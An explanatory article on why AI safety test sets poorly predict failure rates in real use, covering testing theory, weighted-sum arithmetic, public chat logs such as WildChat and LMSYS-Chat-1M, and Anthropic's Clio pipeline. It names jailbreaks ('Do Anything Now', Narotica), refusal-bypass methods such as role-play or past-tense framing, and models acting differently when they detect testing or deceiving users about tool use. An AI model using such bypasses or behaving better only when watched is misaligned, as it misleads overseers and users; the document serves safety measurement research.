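# How Real User Requests to AI Assistants Differ from Safety Test Prompts

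## What a safety test measures and what real traffic is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests written in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue the text it receives. Before a company releases a new model, its staff and often outside researchers test how it responds to requests for something dangerous, illegal or abusive. They send it prompts that they wrote, generated or selected for the purpose, and count the bad replies. After release, the prompts come from the public, who have their own reasons for writing and their own phrasing, so the test results may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

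A prompt is the text a model responds to, which includes the user's latest message, any earlier conversation and any instructions the company has placed before it. One user message and the model's reply make a turn, and a conversation is one or more turns. Traffic means all the requests that real users send to a deployed model, but nobody measures all of it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly at random from ChatGPT and kept the conversation up to each one. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and requests made through other companies' software. These researchers work at OpenAI, so they get closer to real traffic than almost anyone, but they still describe their rates as most representative of the filtered traffic they sampled.

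A safety test set is a fixed collection of prompts that researchers use to measure how often a model responds unsafely. The test failure rate is the percentage of those prompts that draw an unsafe response. Developers often report the percentage of safe responses instead, so that higher is better. A test prompt about burglary might read, "Give me step-by-step instructions for opening a neighbour's locked front door without a key." A real user might type, "hi, my landlord keeps letting himself in when im at work, is he allowed?? lease pasted below, can you write him something not too rude", and then paste four pages of lease.

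Both examples are invented. The first is short and grammatical and nearly states a bad purpose, and the model is expected to decline. The second has no bad purpose, but a model can still fail on it by making up a clause of the lease or falsely claiming to have looked up a law. The statistics include this second kind of failure only if the researchers chose to track it. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Some were disallowed content, such as sexual or hateful text, and others were misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, which a model can do even when the request is harmless.

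A hundred thousand replies are too many for a team to read, so programs label them. A moderation classifier is a program that labels text by category of harmful content, and any text it labels harmful is "flagged", even if the label is wrong. Williams and colleagues used language models as graders in much the same way. They gave GPT-5 Thinking written instructions for each category, and it labelled the final reply in each conversation. They had validated these graders but acknowledge that the labels may be imperfect.

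Classifier errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 15 replies in 100,000 are unsafe, and a classifier catches all 15 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless replies. About 100 of its roughly 115 flags are then mistakes. The measured failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares open models on the same prompts under narrower and broader definitions. GPT-OSS, from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of replies, while Gemma, from Google, produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. How the two compare therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

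### Two purposes of testing

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of software testing. In debug testing, engineers look for defects to fix, so they concentrate on the inputs most likely to expose them. In operational testing, they run the program on the same statistical mix of inputs it will receive in use and observe any failures. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of the program's reliability, and only if the mix is representative.

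Frankl and colleagues compared debug testing and operational testing mathematically, asking which leaves a program more reliable once engineers have fixed the failures that testing found. Each did better in some cases. Debug testing can waste effort on failures that would almost never occur in use. Operational testing finds the frequent failures first, but it finds the others "by accident, so to speak". They also report that experienced developers of software such as flight control were profoundly disturbed by the suggestion that they stop hunting for bugs.

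One purpose of AI safety testing is to find out whether a model can fail under pressure, and the other is to estimate how often it will fail in use. Red-teaming, in which evaluators deliberately search for vulnerabilities, serves the first purpose. A red team can tailor its inputs to a particular system, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and so reach worst-case behaviour. The report cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

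Most large test sets also serve the first purpose, and developers are fairly open about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with its flagship model in September, includes scores on challenging examples from past user conversations. OpenAI built that set around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It repeats the warning for its tests concerning teenage users and for its jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse.

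The effect of a test writer's choices is easiest to see when a test becomes too easy. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described its standard test of requests for disallowed content as "relatively saturated" because recent models passed it almost perfectly, so it no longer distinguished better models from worse ones. The company therefore wrote a harder set and planned to stop publishing the old one. This is sensible for measuring progress, but a model's score falls when its developer switches sets, even though neither the model nor its users have changed.

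Safety testers don't just use a random sample of real traffic, mainly because rare failures take huge samples to find. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many independent prompts a tester needs so that a model with a given failure rate has less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. A failure rate of one in 100 requires 299 prompts, and one in 100,000 requires 299,572. (Kaur works in the research arm of a security vendor, but this calculation is elementary probability that anyone can check.) Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations will probably never show.

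Extrapolation is a partial way around this problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query elicits the bad behaviour, measures how the highest of those probabilities grow with the number of queries, and projects the trend to deployment scale. From 1,000 queries, it forecasts the worst query expected among 100,000. The paper acknowledges that the forecasts can be sensitive to the particular test set, so the choice of prompts still matters.

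Both kinds of measurement are therefore useful, and OpenAI now publishes both. Its system card for GPT-5.6 reports results on hard prompts alongside a forecast of how much disallowed content will change in use. OpenAI's post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the forecasting method as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming. The accuracy of these forecasts is a separate, empirical question. Problems arise when someone treats results on hard prompts as a forecast of how the model will behave in real use.

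### The weighted sum

A little arithmetic shows how far wrong that reading can go. Sort all traffic into kinds of request, numbered by *k*, so that every request belongs to exactly one kind. Let *w*ₖ be the share of traffic that is of kind *k*, and let *f*ₖ be the probability that the model fails on a request of that kind. The overall failure rate in use is

*r* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *f*ₖ

that is, multiply each share by its failure probability and add up the products. The shares sum to one. A test failure rate is the same sort of sum with different weights, since the share of each kind is now whatever the test's author put in. Nothing forces those weights to resemble the real ones.

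Suppose a model fails on 5% of openly harmful prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and openly harmful prompts make up 0.1% of its traffic.

| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic (*w*) | Turns per 100,000 | Failure probability (*f*) | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 0.1% | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 99,900 | 0.01% | about 10 |
| All traffic | 100% | 100,000 | about 0.015% | about 15 |

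The model is 500 times more likely to fail on a harmful prompt than on an ordinary one, but ordinary prompts still cause two thirds of the failures because there are so many more of them. A test made only of openly harmful prompts misses those failures, and its 5% failure rate is more than 300 times the true rate of 0.015% in real traffic.

Ranking two models by their test failure rates can even put them in the wrong order. A second model that fails on 2.5% of harmful prompts and 0.02% of ordinary ones would have half the first model's test failure rate, but it would produce about 22 or 23 failures per 100,000 turns instead of 15.

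Ordinary prompts do not always cause most failures. If openly harmful prompts were 1% of traffic, they would cause about 50 failures per 100,000 turns, compared with 10 from all other prompts, and a test using only harmful prompts would cover five sixths of the total. Which group causes more failures depends on each group's share of traffic, and only records of real use can show those shares.

The example also shows why test authors include so many hard cases. On a representative sample of 520 prompts from this invented traffic, the first model would have about a 92% chance of not failing at all. On 520 openly harmful prompts, it would fail about 26 times, which gives researchers enough failures to analyze.

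Kaur states the general limit formally, with Q as the distribution of test prompts and P as the distribution of prompts in deployment. If a model passes all 520 test prompts drawn from Q, its failure rate on Q is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This result gives no upper bound on the failure rate on P without an assumption linking the two distributions, because all the failures could be on prompts that are very rare in Q but very common in P. That is a worst case, and nobody thinks real models fail only on prompts that testers never try. Still, any bound on P depends on the linking assumption, which testers seldom write down.

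*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* averages a model's failure rate over 90 equally weighted test prompts, multiplies it by the number of queries a deployed service expects, and presents the result as expected safety incidents. This calculation leaves out the mix of requests that real users send. It would be right for a service whose users sent only those 90 prompts, in equal numbers.

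A test author who knows how common each kind of request is in real traffic can correct the distortion by testing heavily where failures are likely, then weighting the results for each kind by its true share. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for estimating rare failures. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tried a rough version with public data in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They multiplied the non-refusal rate for each category in AIR 2024, a safety test set, by that category's prevalence in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

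Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 19.4% of the test's sexual prompts and 15.2% of its prompts about violence and extremism. Sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat, while violence and extremism made up 0.79%. Weighting the failure rates by these shares gives about 1,150 and 120 failures per 100,000 queries, a tenfold difference even though the unweighted rates are similar.

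Yu and colleagues do not offer these as precise estimates, and they point out that WildChat has its own sampling biases. A second weakness, which matters more for what follows, is that the multiplication assumes the model would fail on real sexual requests as often as it failed on the test's sexual prompts. A love scene that a classifier flagged and a test prompt written to break a usage policy can have the same category label but otherwise have very little in common.

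### Differences that move both terms

Even when the shares match, real and test prompts under one label can differ in topic, stated intent, form, language and setting, and each of these can raise or lower *f*ₖ as well as *w*ₖ.

A safety test covers only the topics its author lists. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only predefined, known risks, though they coded the benchmarks manually and ask readers to treat the counts as indicative. A topic missing from the list has zero weight in the test, and its failure probability is unmeasured.

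Test prompts tend to state a harmful intent, which can make test results overstate or understate how safely a model handles real requests. Someone who means harm may never state it. OpenAI's self-harm and violence tests for GPT-6 Astra include conversations the company calls especially challenging, in which typically no single message reveals the intent but the whole exchange can. A model could do well on blunt requests and badly on these. But most people who ask how poisons work have an innocent reason, and a reply that would count as a failure if the user had declared a plan to poison someone is an ordinary answer to a novelist or a worried parent.

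A request's form is everything about how it looks, including its wording, its length and whether it stands alone. Kaur cites published attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting a request in the past tense, encoding it or framing it as role-play, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with one way of asking. In Yu and colleagues' review, 68% of the benchmarks relied on isolated single turns, so they cannot detect failures that need a conversation to develop.

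An English-only test similarly gives every other language a weight of zero. Failures may well be more likely in those languages, because translation is on Kaur's list of ways to get past a refusal.

The setting in which a model runs can make a test's failure rate higher or lower than the rate in real use. OpenAI ran its challenging-prompt and jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the additional safeguards, such as classifiers, that it uses in production, so the failure rate on those prompts should be higher in the test than for users. A model may also infer that it is being tested and behave differently, and if it behaves better, the test failure rate will be too low. A model that can edit files or make purchases can also do harm through an action while its written reply looks fine. OpenAI therefore scores actions in its agentic tests, since scoring only the final message would miss that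 harm.

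## Public logs of real conversations and who is in them

To work out what share of traffic each kind of request makes up, researchers need a record of what people ask. AI companies have the most complete records but keep nearly all of the text private, so outsiders rely on a few public logs of conversations. Academics made some of these logs by running a free chatbot and publishing what visitors typed, and others by collecting conversations that users had posted online. Neither method gives a random sample of the people who use ChatGPT or Claude.

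### How researchers gathered the logs

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe two chatbots they set up on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI demos. One used GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other used GPT-4. Both were free and required no account. Before chatting, visitors had to accept terms covering the collection, use and sharing of their data, then agree in a separate pop-up to its publication. The service stored each message with the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and some technical details of the browser.

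It stored single turns, so the researchers joined 2,713,695 turns into conversations by matching IP addresses, browser details and the earlier text included in each request. They relaxed the address match where necessary because some visitors' addresses changed mid-conversation. They set aside 14,743 conversations for a benchmark and released 1,039,785 from 204,736 addresses, dated 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024. Automated tools removed names, phone numbers and similar details. The release replaces each address with a hash, a code that is always the same for a given address but does not reveal it. The GPT-4 chatbot was offline from July to October 2023 because the budget ran short, so the log contains only GPT-3.5 conversations for those months.

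*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. They come from a website the researchers already ran, which offered a demo of Vicuna, an open model, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models and vote for the better answer. The log includes conversations from visitors who talked to one model, compared two of their own choosing, or put a question to two anonymous models picked at random. Visitors accepted the site's terms of use and did not register. Nearly half of the conversations are with one version of Vicuna, largely because it was the default. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal information but deliberately left in abuse, duplicates and junk so that the log would reflect what people really sent.

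ToxicChat comes from the same Vicuna demo, which carried a notice that the service "reserves the right to distribute" users' dialogue. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, took a random sample of messages from 30 March to 12 April 2023, kept only the first message of each conversation, and dropped the few that were not in English. Four researchers labelled 5,687 messages by hand as toxic or not, which is a little over half of the set, despite its reputation as hand-labelled. They accepted an automated tool's verdict that another 4,668 were harmless. In a trial, the tool missed one toxic message out of 48. After some final removals, the set has 10,166 messages, of which 7.1% are toxic.

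The other method collects conversations that users have already made public. ShareGPT grew out of a Chrome extension that let ChatGPT users publish conversations they selected, as *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) explains, and the version that Zhao and colleagues examined has 94,145 conversations. For *ShareChat* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues collected conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity (an assistant built around web search), which all let users create a public link to a conversation. They searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, for addresses in each company's link format, then used an automated browser to open each page and save the text.

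This produced 142,808 conversations, each included only because a user had chosen to make a link to it and the archive had a record of that link. Of these, 102,740 were with ChatGPT and only 946 with Claude. Yan and colleagues can't say how much of this imbalance comes from sharing habits and how much from their sampling.

Zhao's group kept its chatbots running, and WildChat-4.8M extends the first log to July 2025. The version without flagged conversations holds 3,199,860. According to Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, the full version adds about 1.54 million that classifiers labelled toxic. These make up about a third of the total. Researchers should check which version they have, because anyone who estimates the prevalence of harmful requests from the smaller one will get a number close to zero, since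 the flagged conversations have been removed.

| Log | Dates | Size | Consent | Who the users are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations, 204,736 IP addresses | Two screens, the second about publication | Visitors to a free GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 chatbot |
| WildChat-4.8M | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3,199,860 conversations without flagged ones (about 4.7 million with them), 1,833,730 IP addresses for the smaller version | Opt-in, as for WildChat | Visitors to the same service, plus many scripts |
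| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations, 210,479 IP addresses | Terms of use | Visitors to the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena |
| ToxicChat | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | 10,166 first messages | Notice on the site | Visitors to the Vicuna demo |
| ShareGPT | In circulation by March 2023 | 94,145 conversations | Users published the conversations themselves | ChatGPT users with a browser extension |
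| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 conversations | Users created public links, with no separate request for research use | Users of five commercial assistants |

### Who the visitors were

Both big chatbot projects warn that their visitors were unusually technical. Zhao and colleagues expect that most people on Hugging Face have some connection to the IT community, and note that links to their chatbot spread through particular Reddit forums. Zheng and colleagues say their visitors were mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

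Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat-4.8M with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations among the least active WildChat visitors and 5.1% among the least active Copilot users. They also compared the overall mix of subjects, using a statistical distance that is zero when two mixes are identical. WildChat was 0.28 away from Copilot's least active users and 0.19 away from its most active ones, so a typical WildChat visitor looks more like a Copilot power user than an occasional one.

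Copilot is an unusual basis for comparison, though, because it is attached to a search engine, the study covered only its English interface, and simple factual lookups made up about half of its tasks even at the end of the period. Some of the difference must come from Copilot's peculiarities. The bias is in the direction Zhao and colleagues expected, but its size could be quite different for ChatGPT users.

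Anonymity is harder to pin down. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot without accounts attracts people who want to write things they would avoid on a site that knows who they are. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, mostly as sexual, against 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. That looks like support until one remembers that LMSYS visitors did not register either. Anonymity may raise both numbers, but it can't explain why one is twice the other. (The LMSYS figure also rests on a sample of only 1,000 conversations, so the ratio is rough.)

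A small number of very persistent people account for at least part of WildChat's total. Zhao and colleagues searched for jailbreak prompts that visitors had copied from the internet. The most common, an instruction to write explicit stories as a character called Narotica, appeared 3,903 times from 211 IP addresses, or about 18 times per address. A more general jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times from 531 addresses, or about four times each. The sexual share of WildChat that Yu and colleagues used as a weight therefore depends partly on how often a few people came back. It also includes only what a classifier flagged. On the hand-labelled part of ToxicChat, OpenAI's classifier of the time caught only 11.7% of the messages that the researchers had judged toxic.

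People who come to compare or break models appear mainly in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes that log as a record of people evaluating models, with shorter exchanges and more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than WildChat. This is slightly overstated, because it assumes that every visitor was ranking two answers, and the log also includes ordinary chats with a single model. But *Clio* (2024), which presents Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations in bulk, also found more prompts designed to test a model's limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M than on Claude.ai, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content.

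The LMSYS log mixes ordinary requests with visitors' own tests of the models, which makes it awkward to use for safety research. Someone who asks for a racist joke to see whether Vicuna will refuse is writing a test prompt, but the request is logged as real use, and its text doesn't show whether the person wanted the joke. The log therefore probably overstates how often ordinary users ask for abusive material, and a safety test set drawn from it will look more natural than it is.

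The moderation classifier flagged a smaller share of user turns in collections of conversations that people chose to share than in WildChat, at 0.16% in ShareGPT and 2.9% in ShareChat. Yan and colleagues note that people probably share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. ShareChat's conversations are also longer, averaging 4.62 turns against 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, perhaps because people rarely find a quick question worth sharing. The flagged rate in ShareChat is about eighteen times that in ShareGPT, which is a reason not to treat shared conversations as a single kind of sample. The two collections cover different years and products, and the two research teams ran the classifier at different times.

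Yan and colleagues argue that shared conversations have one advantage in that users did not know researchers were watching while they typed. People who know they are being observed may behave better than usual, but WildChat's visitors clicked through two warnings about publication and still sent more flagged messages than people who shared their conversations voluntarily. If the warnings put anyone off, it was probably people with something private to discuss, such as an illness or a debt, and their conversations would be missing from the log.

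### Text that nobody typed

Zheng and colleagues found early on that some messages in the LMSYS log may have come from scripts. They took 100,000 English conversations from the log, discarded very short and very long prompts, and used an algorithm to sort the rest into 20 topic clusters. Two clusters contained many near-identical messages with the same template, which the researchers suspect were submitted in batches by programs. Clusters vary in size, so these two don't necessarily make up a tenth of the log. The researchers kept the messages in and cautioned that the topic chart might not reflect real use.

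The same problem is much worse in the newer WildChat release. Hicke and Tomlinson saw huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and traced them to prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translating text or picking out the names in it. Someone was apparently using the free chatbot to run GPT models in bulk. The researchers excluded all conversations from September 2024 onward. They found that removing the remaining templated prompts from the earlier conversations made no significant difference to the trends they were studying.

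Suh and colleagues measured the repetition while preparing the logs to train a program that imitates users. They started with the 3,199,860 unflagged conversations and removed exact duplicates, conversations that also appear in the first WildChat release, and non-English conversations, which left 1,016,665. They then deleted any conversation whose first message contained a run of seven words that occurred more than 100 times across the whole collection. This removed about three quarters of the remaining conversations, leaving 247,830. The same rule removed a little over a third of the English conversations in the original WildChat, reducing them from 474,405 to 301,396.

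The filter catches real requests as well as scripts, because Suh and colleagues aimed it at formulaic prompts that people copy and paste. In the *Clio* comparison, a large percentage of WildChat conversations asked for a prompt to use in Midjourney, an image generator, which is the sort of task people do with a borrowed template. The filter could also catch a common phrase by accident, and it would miss a script that ran only 90 times. The three-quarters figure is best read as the amount of repeated wording. The share of automated traffic is unknown but presumably large.

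Whether to delete the templated conversations depends on what the log is meant to represent. Suppose 5,000 of the roughly one million English conversations concern some harmful topic, and none of those 5,000 follows a template. The topic's share is 0.5% before the filter and 2% after it. The second number is probably more accurate for a consumer chat product, because people there mostly type their own messages. A company that sells access to developers receives scripted requests all day, so the scripts might belong in a log meant to represent its traffic.

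### Counting people by IP address

Most reported numbers of "users" in these logs are counts of IP addresses. One person who opens the chatbot at home, in a café and at a library appears as three users, while an office sharing one connection can appear as a single user. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which studies story-writing in WildChat, tries to correct the overcounting by grouping addresses in the same place that send very similar conversations. This reduced the 12,947 addresses in its fiction subset to an estimated 10,082 people. The estimate isn't based on any record of real identities, but it suggests that the raw count was about 28% too high for this group.

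The user count for WildChat-4.8M is even less reliable, because the number of distinct addresses spiked along with the templated prompts, and some of its 1.8 million addresses may not represent people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's "users" have only one conversation. It is hard to know how many of them are people who tried the chatbot once, regulars whose address changed, or scripts. *RAW* (2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, notes that the public release of LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers or timestamps, so researchers can't even attempt to correct its user count.

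Shares go wrong as well as head counts. Suppose user *u* has *n*ᵤ conversations, and a fraction *s*ᵤ of them are about some topic. The topic's share of all conversations is

*S* = Σᵤ *n*ᵤ × *s*ᵤ ÷ Σᵤ *n*ᵤ

while the average user's share is just the mean of the *s*ᵤ. The two agree when heavy and light users ask for the same things in the same proportions, which they don't. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped 3,099 addresses from WildChat-4.8M because each had more than 161 conversations or was linked to more than three countries, states or languages. Those were 0.17% of the addresses, and they held about 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the log. If every one of those conversations had been a translation job, translation would have made up at least a fifth of the log, even if only one address in about 590 ever asked for it.

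Neither average is right for every purpose. The overall failure rate is weighted by share of traffic, so heavy ChatGPT users should count heavily when predicting ChatGPT's failures. But WildChat's heavy users are a different group, and a few hundred enthusiasts for a free, anonymous chatbot can shift a percentage that readers will take to describe millions of people.

### Logs from 2026

Newer chat logs repeat the older designs. compar:IA, a French public platform where visitors compare answers from different models, had released 410,016 conversations by May 2026. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times, removed 119 automated identifiers from the platform's standard modes, along with their 13,886 conversations, or 3.7%. That is far less scripted material than in WildChat-4.8M, but compar:IA shares the LMSYS problem that its visitors have come to a site for comparing models. *Bowling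 with ChatGPT* uses a more promising source, complete ChatGPT histories obtained through people's right to request their own records under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Its conversations have nearly twice as many turns as those of heavy WildChat users, but it includes only people willing to hand over their entire history.

More new data is available for coding agents, which are models that read and edit a project's files and run commands over many steps. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public GitHub repositories, where projects store their code. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and attaches it to the code they save. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. The researchers describe these developers as early adopters who may not resemble other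 users.

Attaching sessions to saved code creates a subtler bias, because sessions that go badly enough for the developer to abandon them may never enter the log. In Baumann and colleagues' data, a language model rated the recorded sessions 73.2 out of 100 for success on average. They calculate that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and left out of the log, and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. The missing sessions could be the most interesting ones for safety.

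*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) adds 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories to an earlier batch from SWE-chat. The added sessions come from a search of GitHub for files in which SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, had saved the conversation. This method finds developers who left the files in a public project, whether or not they considered who might read them.

The largest collection, *AgentLogs* (2026), gathers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular public GitHub repositories. Users didn't have to opt in or export anything, because GitHub shows the full record of every task that its cloud agents carry out in public repositories. Nearly all the sessions come from a single product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. For that product in those repositories, the collection is close to real traffic, including failures, and no public chat log comes as close. It leaves out private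 repositories and the agents that developers run on their own machines. TraceLab, a collection mentioned in *AgentLogs*, does cover local agents, but its creators removed the prompts, the tool inputs and the agents' output before releasing it.

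## How companies summarise private conversations

AI companies would expose their users if they published records of conversations. In one sample from Claude.ai, about 10% of conversations contained details that could identify a person or a specific organisation or community. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have language models read the conversations, and they publish only counts and short descriptions. Much of what outsiders know about the use of Claude and ChatGPT depends on how accurately those models interpret the conversations and on which conversations the companies give them.

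### From conversation to cluster

Anthropic summarises private conversations with a tool called Clio. The *Clio* paper includes most of the prompts, so a reader can follow a single conversation through the whole process.

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations and records several attributes of each. A simple program can count the turns. For anything that requires reading, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 study) answers a fixed question, usually what the user wanted overall. It has two sentences at most and must leave out names and other proper nouns. One WildChat visitor wanted to know why their "crew in roblox jailbreak" would play ranked matches only when the top crews were online. The model's summary was a request for reasons why a crew in the game Jailbreak might want to face top crews. (It understood that Jailbreak was a game, but it kept the name despite the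 instruction.)

A second model then turns each summary into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until little changes. In symbols, it tries to minimise

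Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ)‖²

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i* and *m*(*x*ᵢ) is the centre nearest to it. Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, however odd it is. Anthropic adjusts the number of clusters to the size of the sample but keeps the number secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much they could do before they appeared as a cluster of their own.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it, then writes a short description of the cluster and a title of up to ten words. The Roblox question ended up in the cluster titled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings".

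A large sample produces thousands of clusters, so the model also groups them into a hierarchy. It looks at about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time and proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, puts each cluster under the category that fits best, and renames the category to suit its contents. It repeats this until the top level is small enough to browse. At the top, the Roblox question belonged to "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", a category too broad to show what the user had asked. Analysts see the clusters as a map or a tree, and can colour them by another attribute, such as language or the share of refusals. Anthropic estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

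The instructions for proposing broader categories tell the model that clusters clearly describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This is sensible for investigators, but it may make harmful use more prominent in the titles than in the traffic.

### Keeping private details out

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarises conversations is instructed to omit private details. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that describes the remaining clusters gets the same instruction, and another model then deletes any cluster whose description still contains private details. Anthropic's definition of private information is broad enough to cover a business with 15 employees.

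To test these layers, Anthropic had a model score text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of summaries. No cluster description scored 3 or lower. The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

That test covered 5,000 conversations according to the paper's main text, but 25,000 according to its list of runs. Either way, there were far fewer cluster descriptions. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as Anthropic assumes in its cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make only 50 clusters. Finding no leaks in 50 independent clusters would rule out only leak rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence.

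A random sample also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic has since reported an audit in which outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers with the abilities and motives that wider access to the tool creates.

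Anthropic did not attempt a formal guarantee, because it is hard to provide one for free text. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar pipeline that does have one, using differential privacy. A process *M* is differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

where the designers choose small values for ε and δ. One record can therefore barely change what the process publishes. This is excellent for privacy, but it also means that a single catastrophic conversation can barely change the output.

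### How accurate the clusters are

Anthropic's main test of Clio's accuracy used conversations with known topics. Researchers listed 20 broad topics, and Claude wrote narrower topics under each, then prompts in 15 languages, and then the rest of each conversation, producing 19,476 transcripts. Clio summarised and clustered these without knowing the topics. Researchers then gave it the 20 topics, and it placed each cluster under the best match. It was right for 94% of transcripts, compared with 5% for random guessing.

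Clio was given the correct list of categories for the last step, which made the task easier. When it had to create its own broad categories, the researchers judged the results by eye and found them mostly sensible, though Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology. On a second set of transcripts, about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the errors partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which they think also made the transcripts worse.

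A synthetic test cannot show how well Clio handles the way people really write. Claude both wrote and summarised these transcripts, so the test leaves out anything Claude would not write. Real users change the subject halfway through, use slang that is only a month old, and use sarcasm.

The test's even mix of topics also hides errors in the estimated shares of rare topics. Suppose Clio misplaces 6% of conversations and scatters them evenly over the other 19 topics. If each topic is 5% of the total, each loses about as many conversations as it gains, and the estimated shares come out right. But a topic that is only 0.1% of traffic keeps 0.094% and picks up about 0.32% from the others, so it looks about four times as common as it is. Real errors wouldn't scatter so evenly, and the distortion could be smaller or larger. Most harmful topics are rare, though, and the test doesn't measure how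 accurately Clio would estimate their shares in a realistic mix.

Anthropic also checked real conversations, which addresses some of these objections. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries. Half were chosen at random, and in the other half the company's safety systems had flagged the last turn. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main errors were in summaries of long conversations on several subjects, which left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

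### Using Clio to find abuse

For safety work, Anthropic does not apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final audit. Only a small group of authorised staff can access the results, which they can trace back to individual accounts.

Clio once grouped many conversations from different accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. After investigating, Anthropic concluded that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. A test that scores one prompt at a time could not have revealed this network, because no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic found another network because many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play.

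Anthropic also runs Clio when it doesn't know what to look for. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and Anthropic clustered a large sample of conversations in which the model did so. Staff used the results to adjust their safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, a model first picked out conversations related in any way to American politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

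The most relevant case for measuring prevalence is a check on Anthropic's own moderation classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

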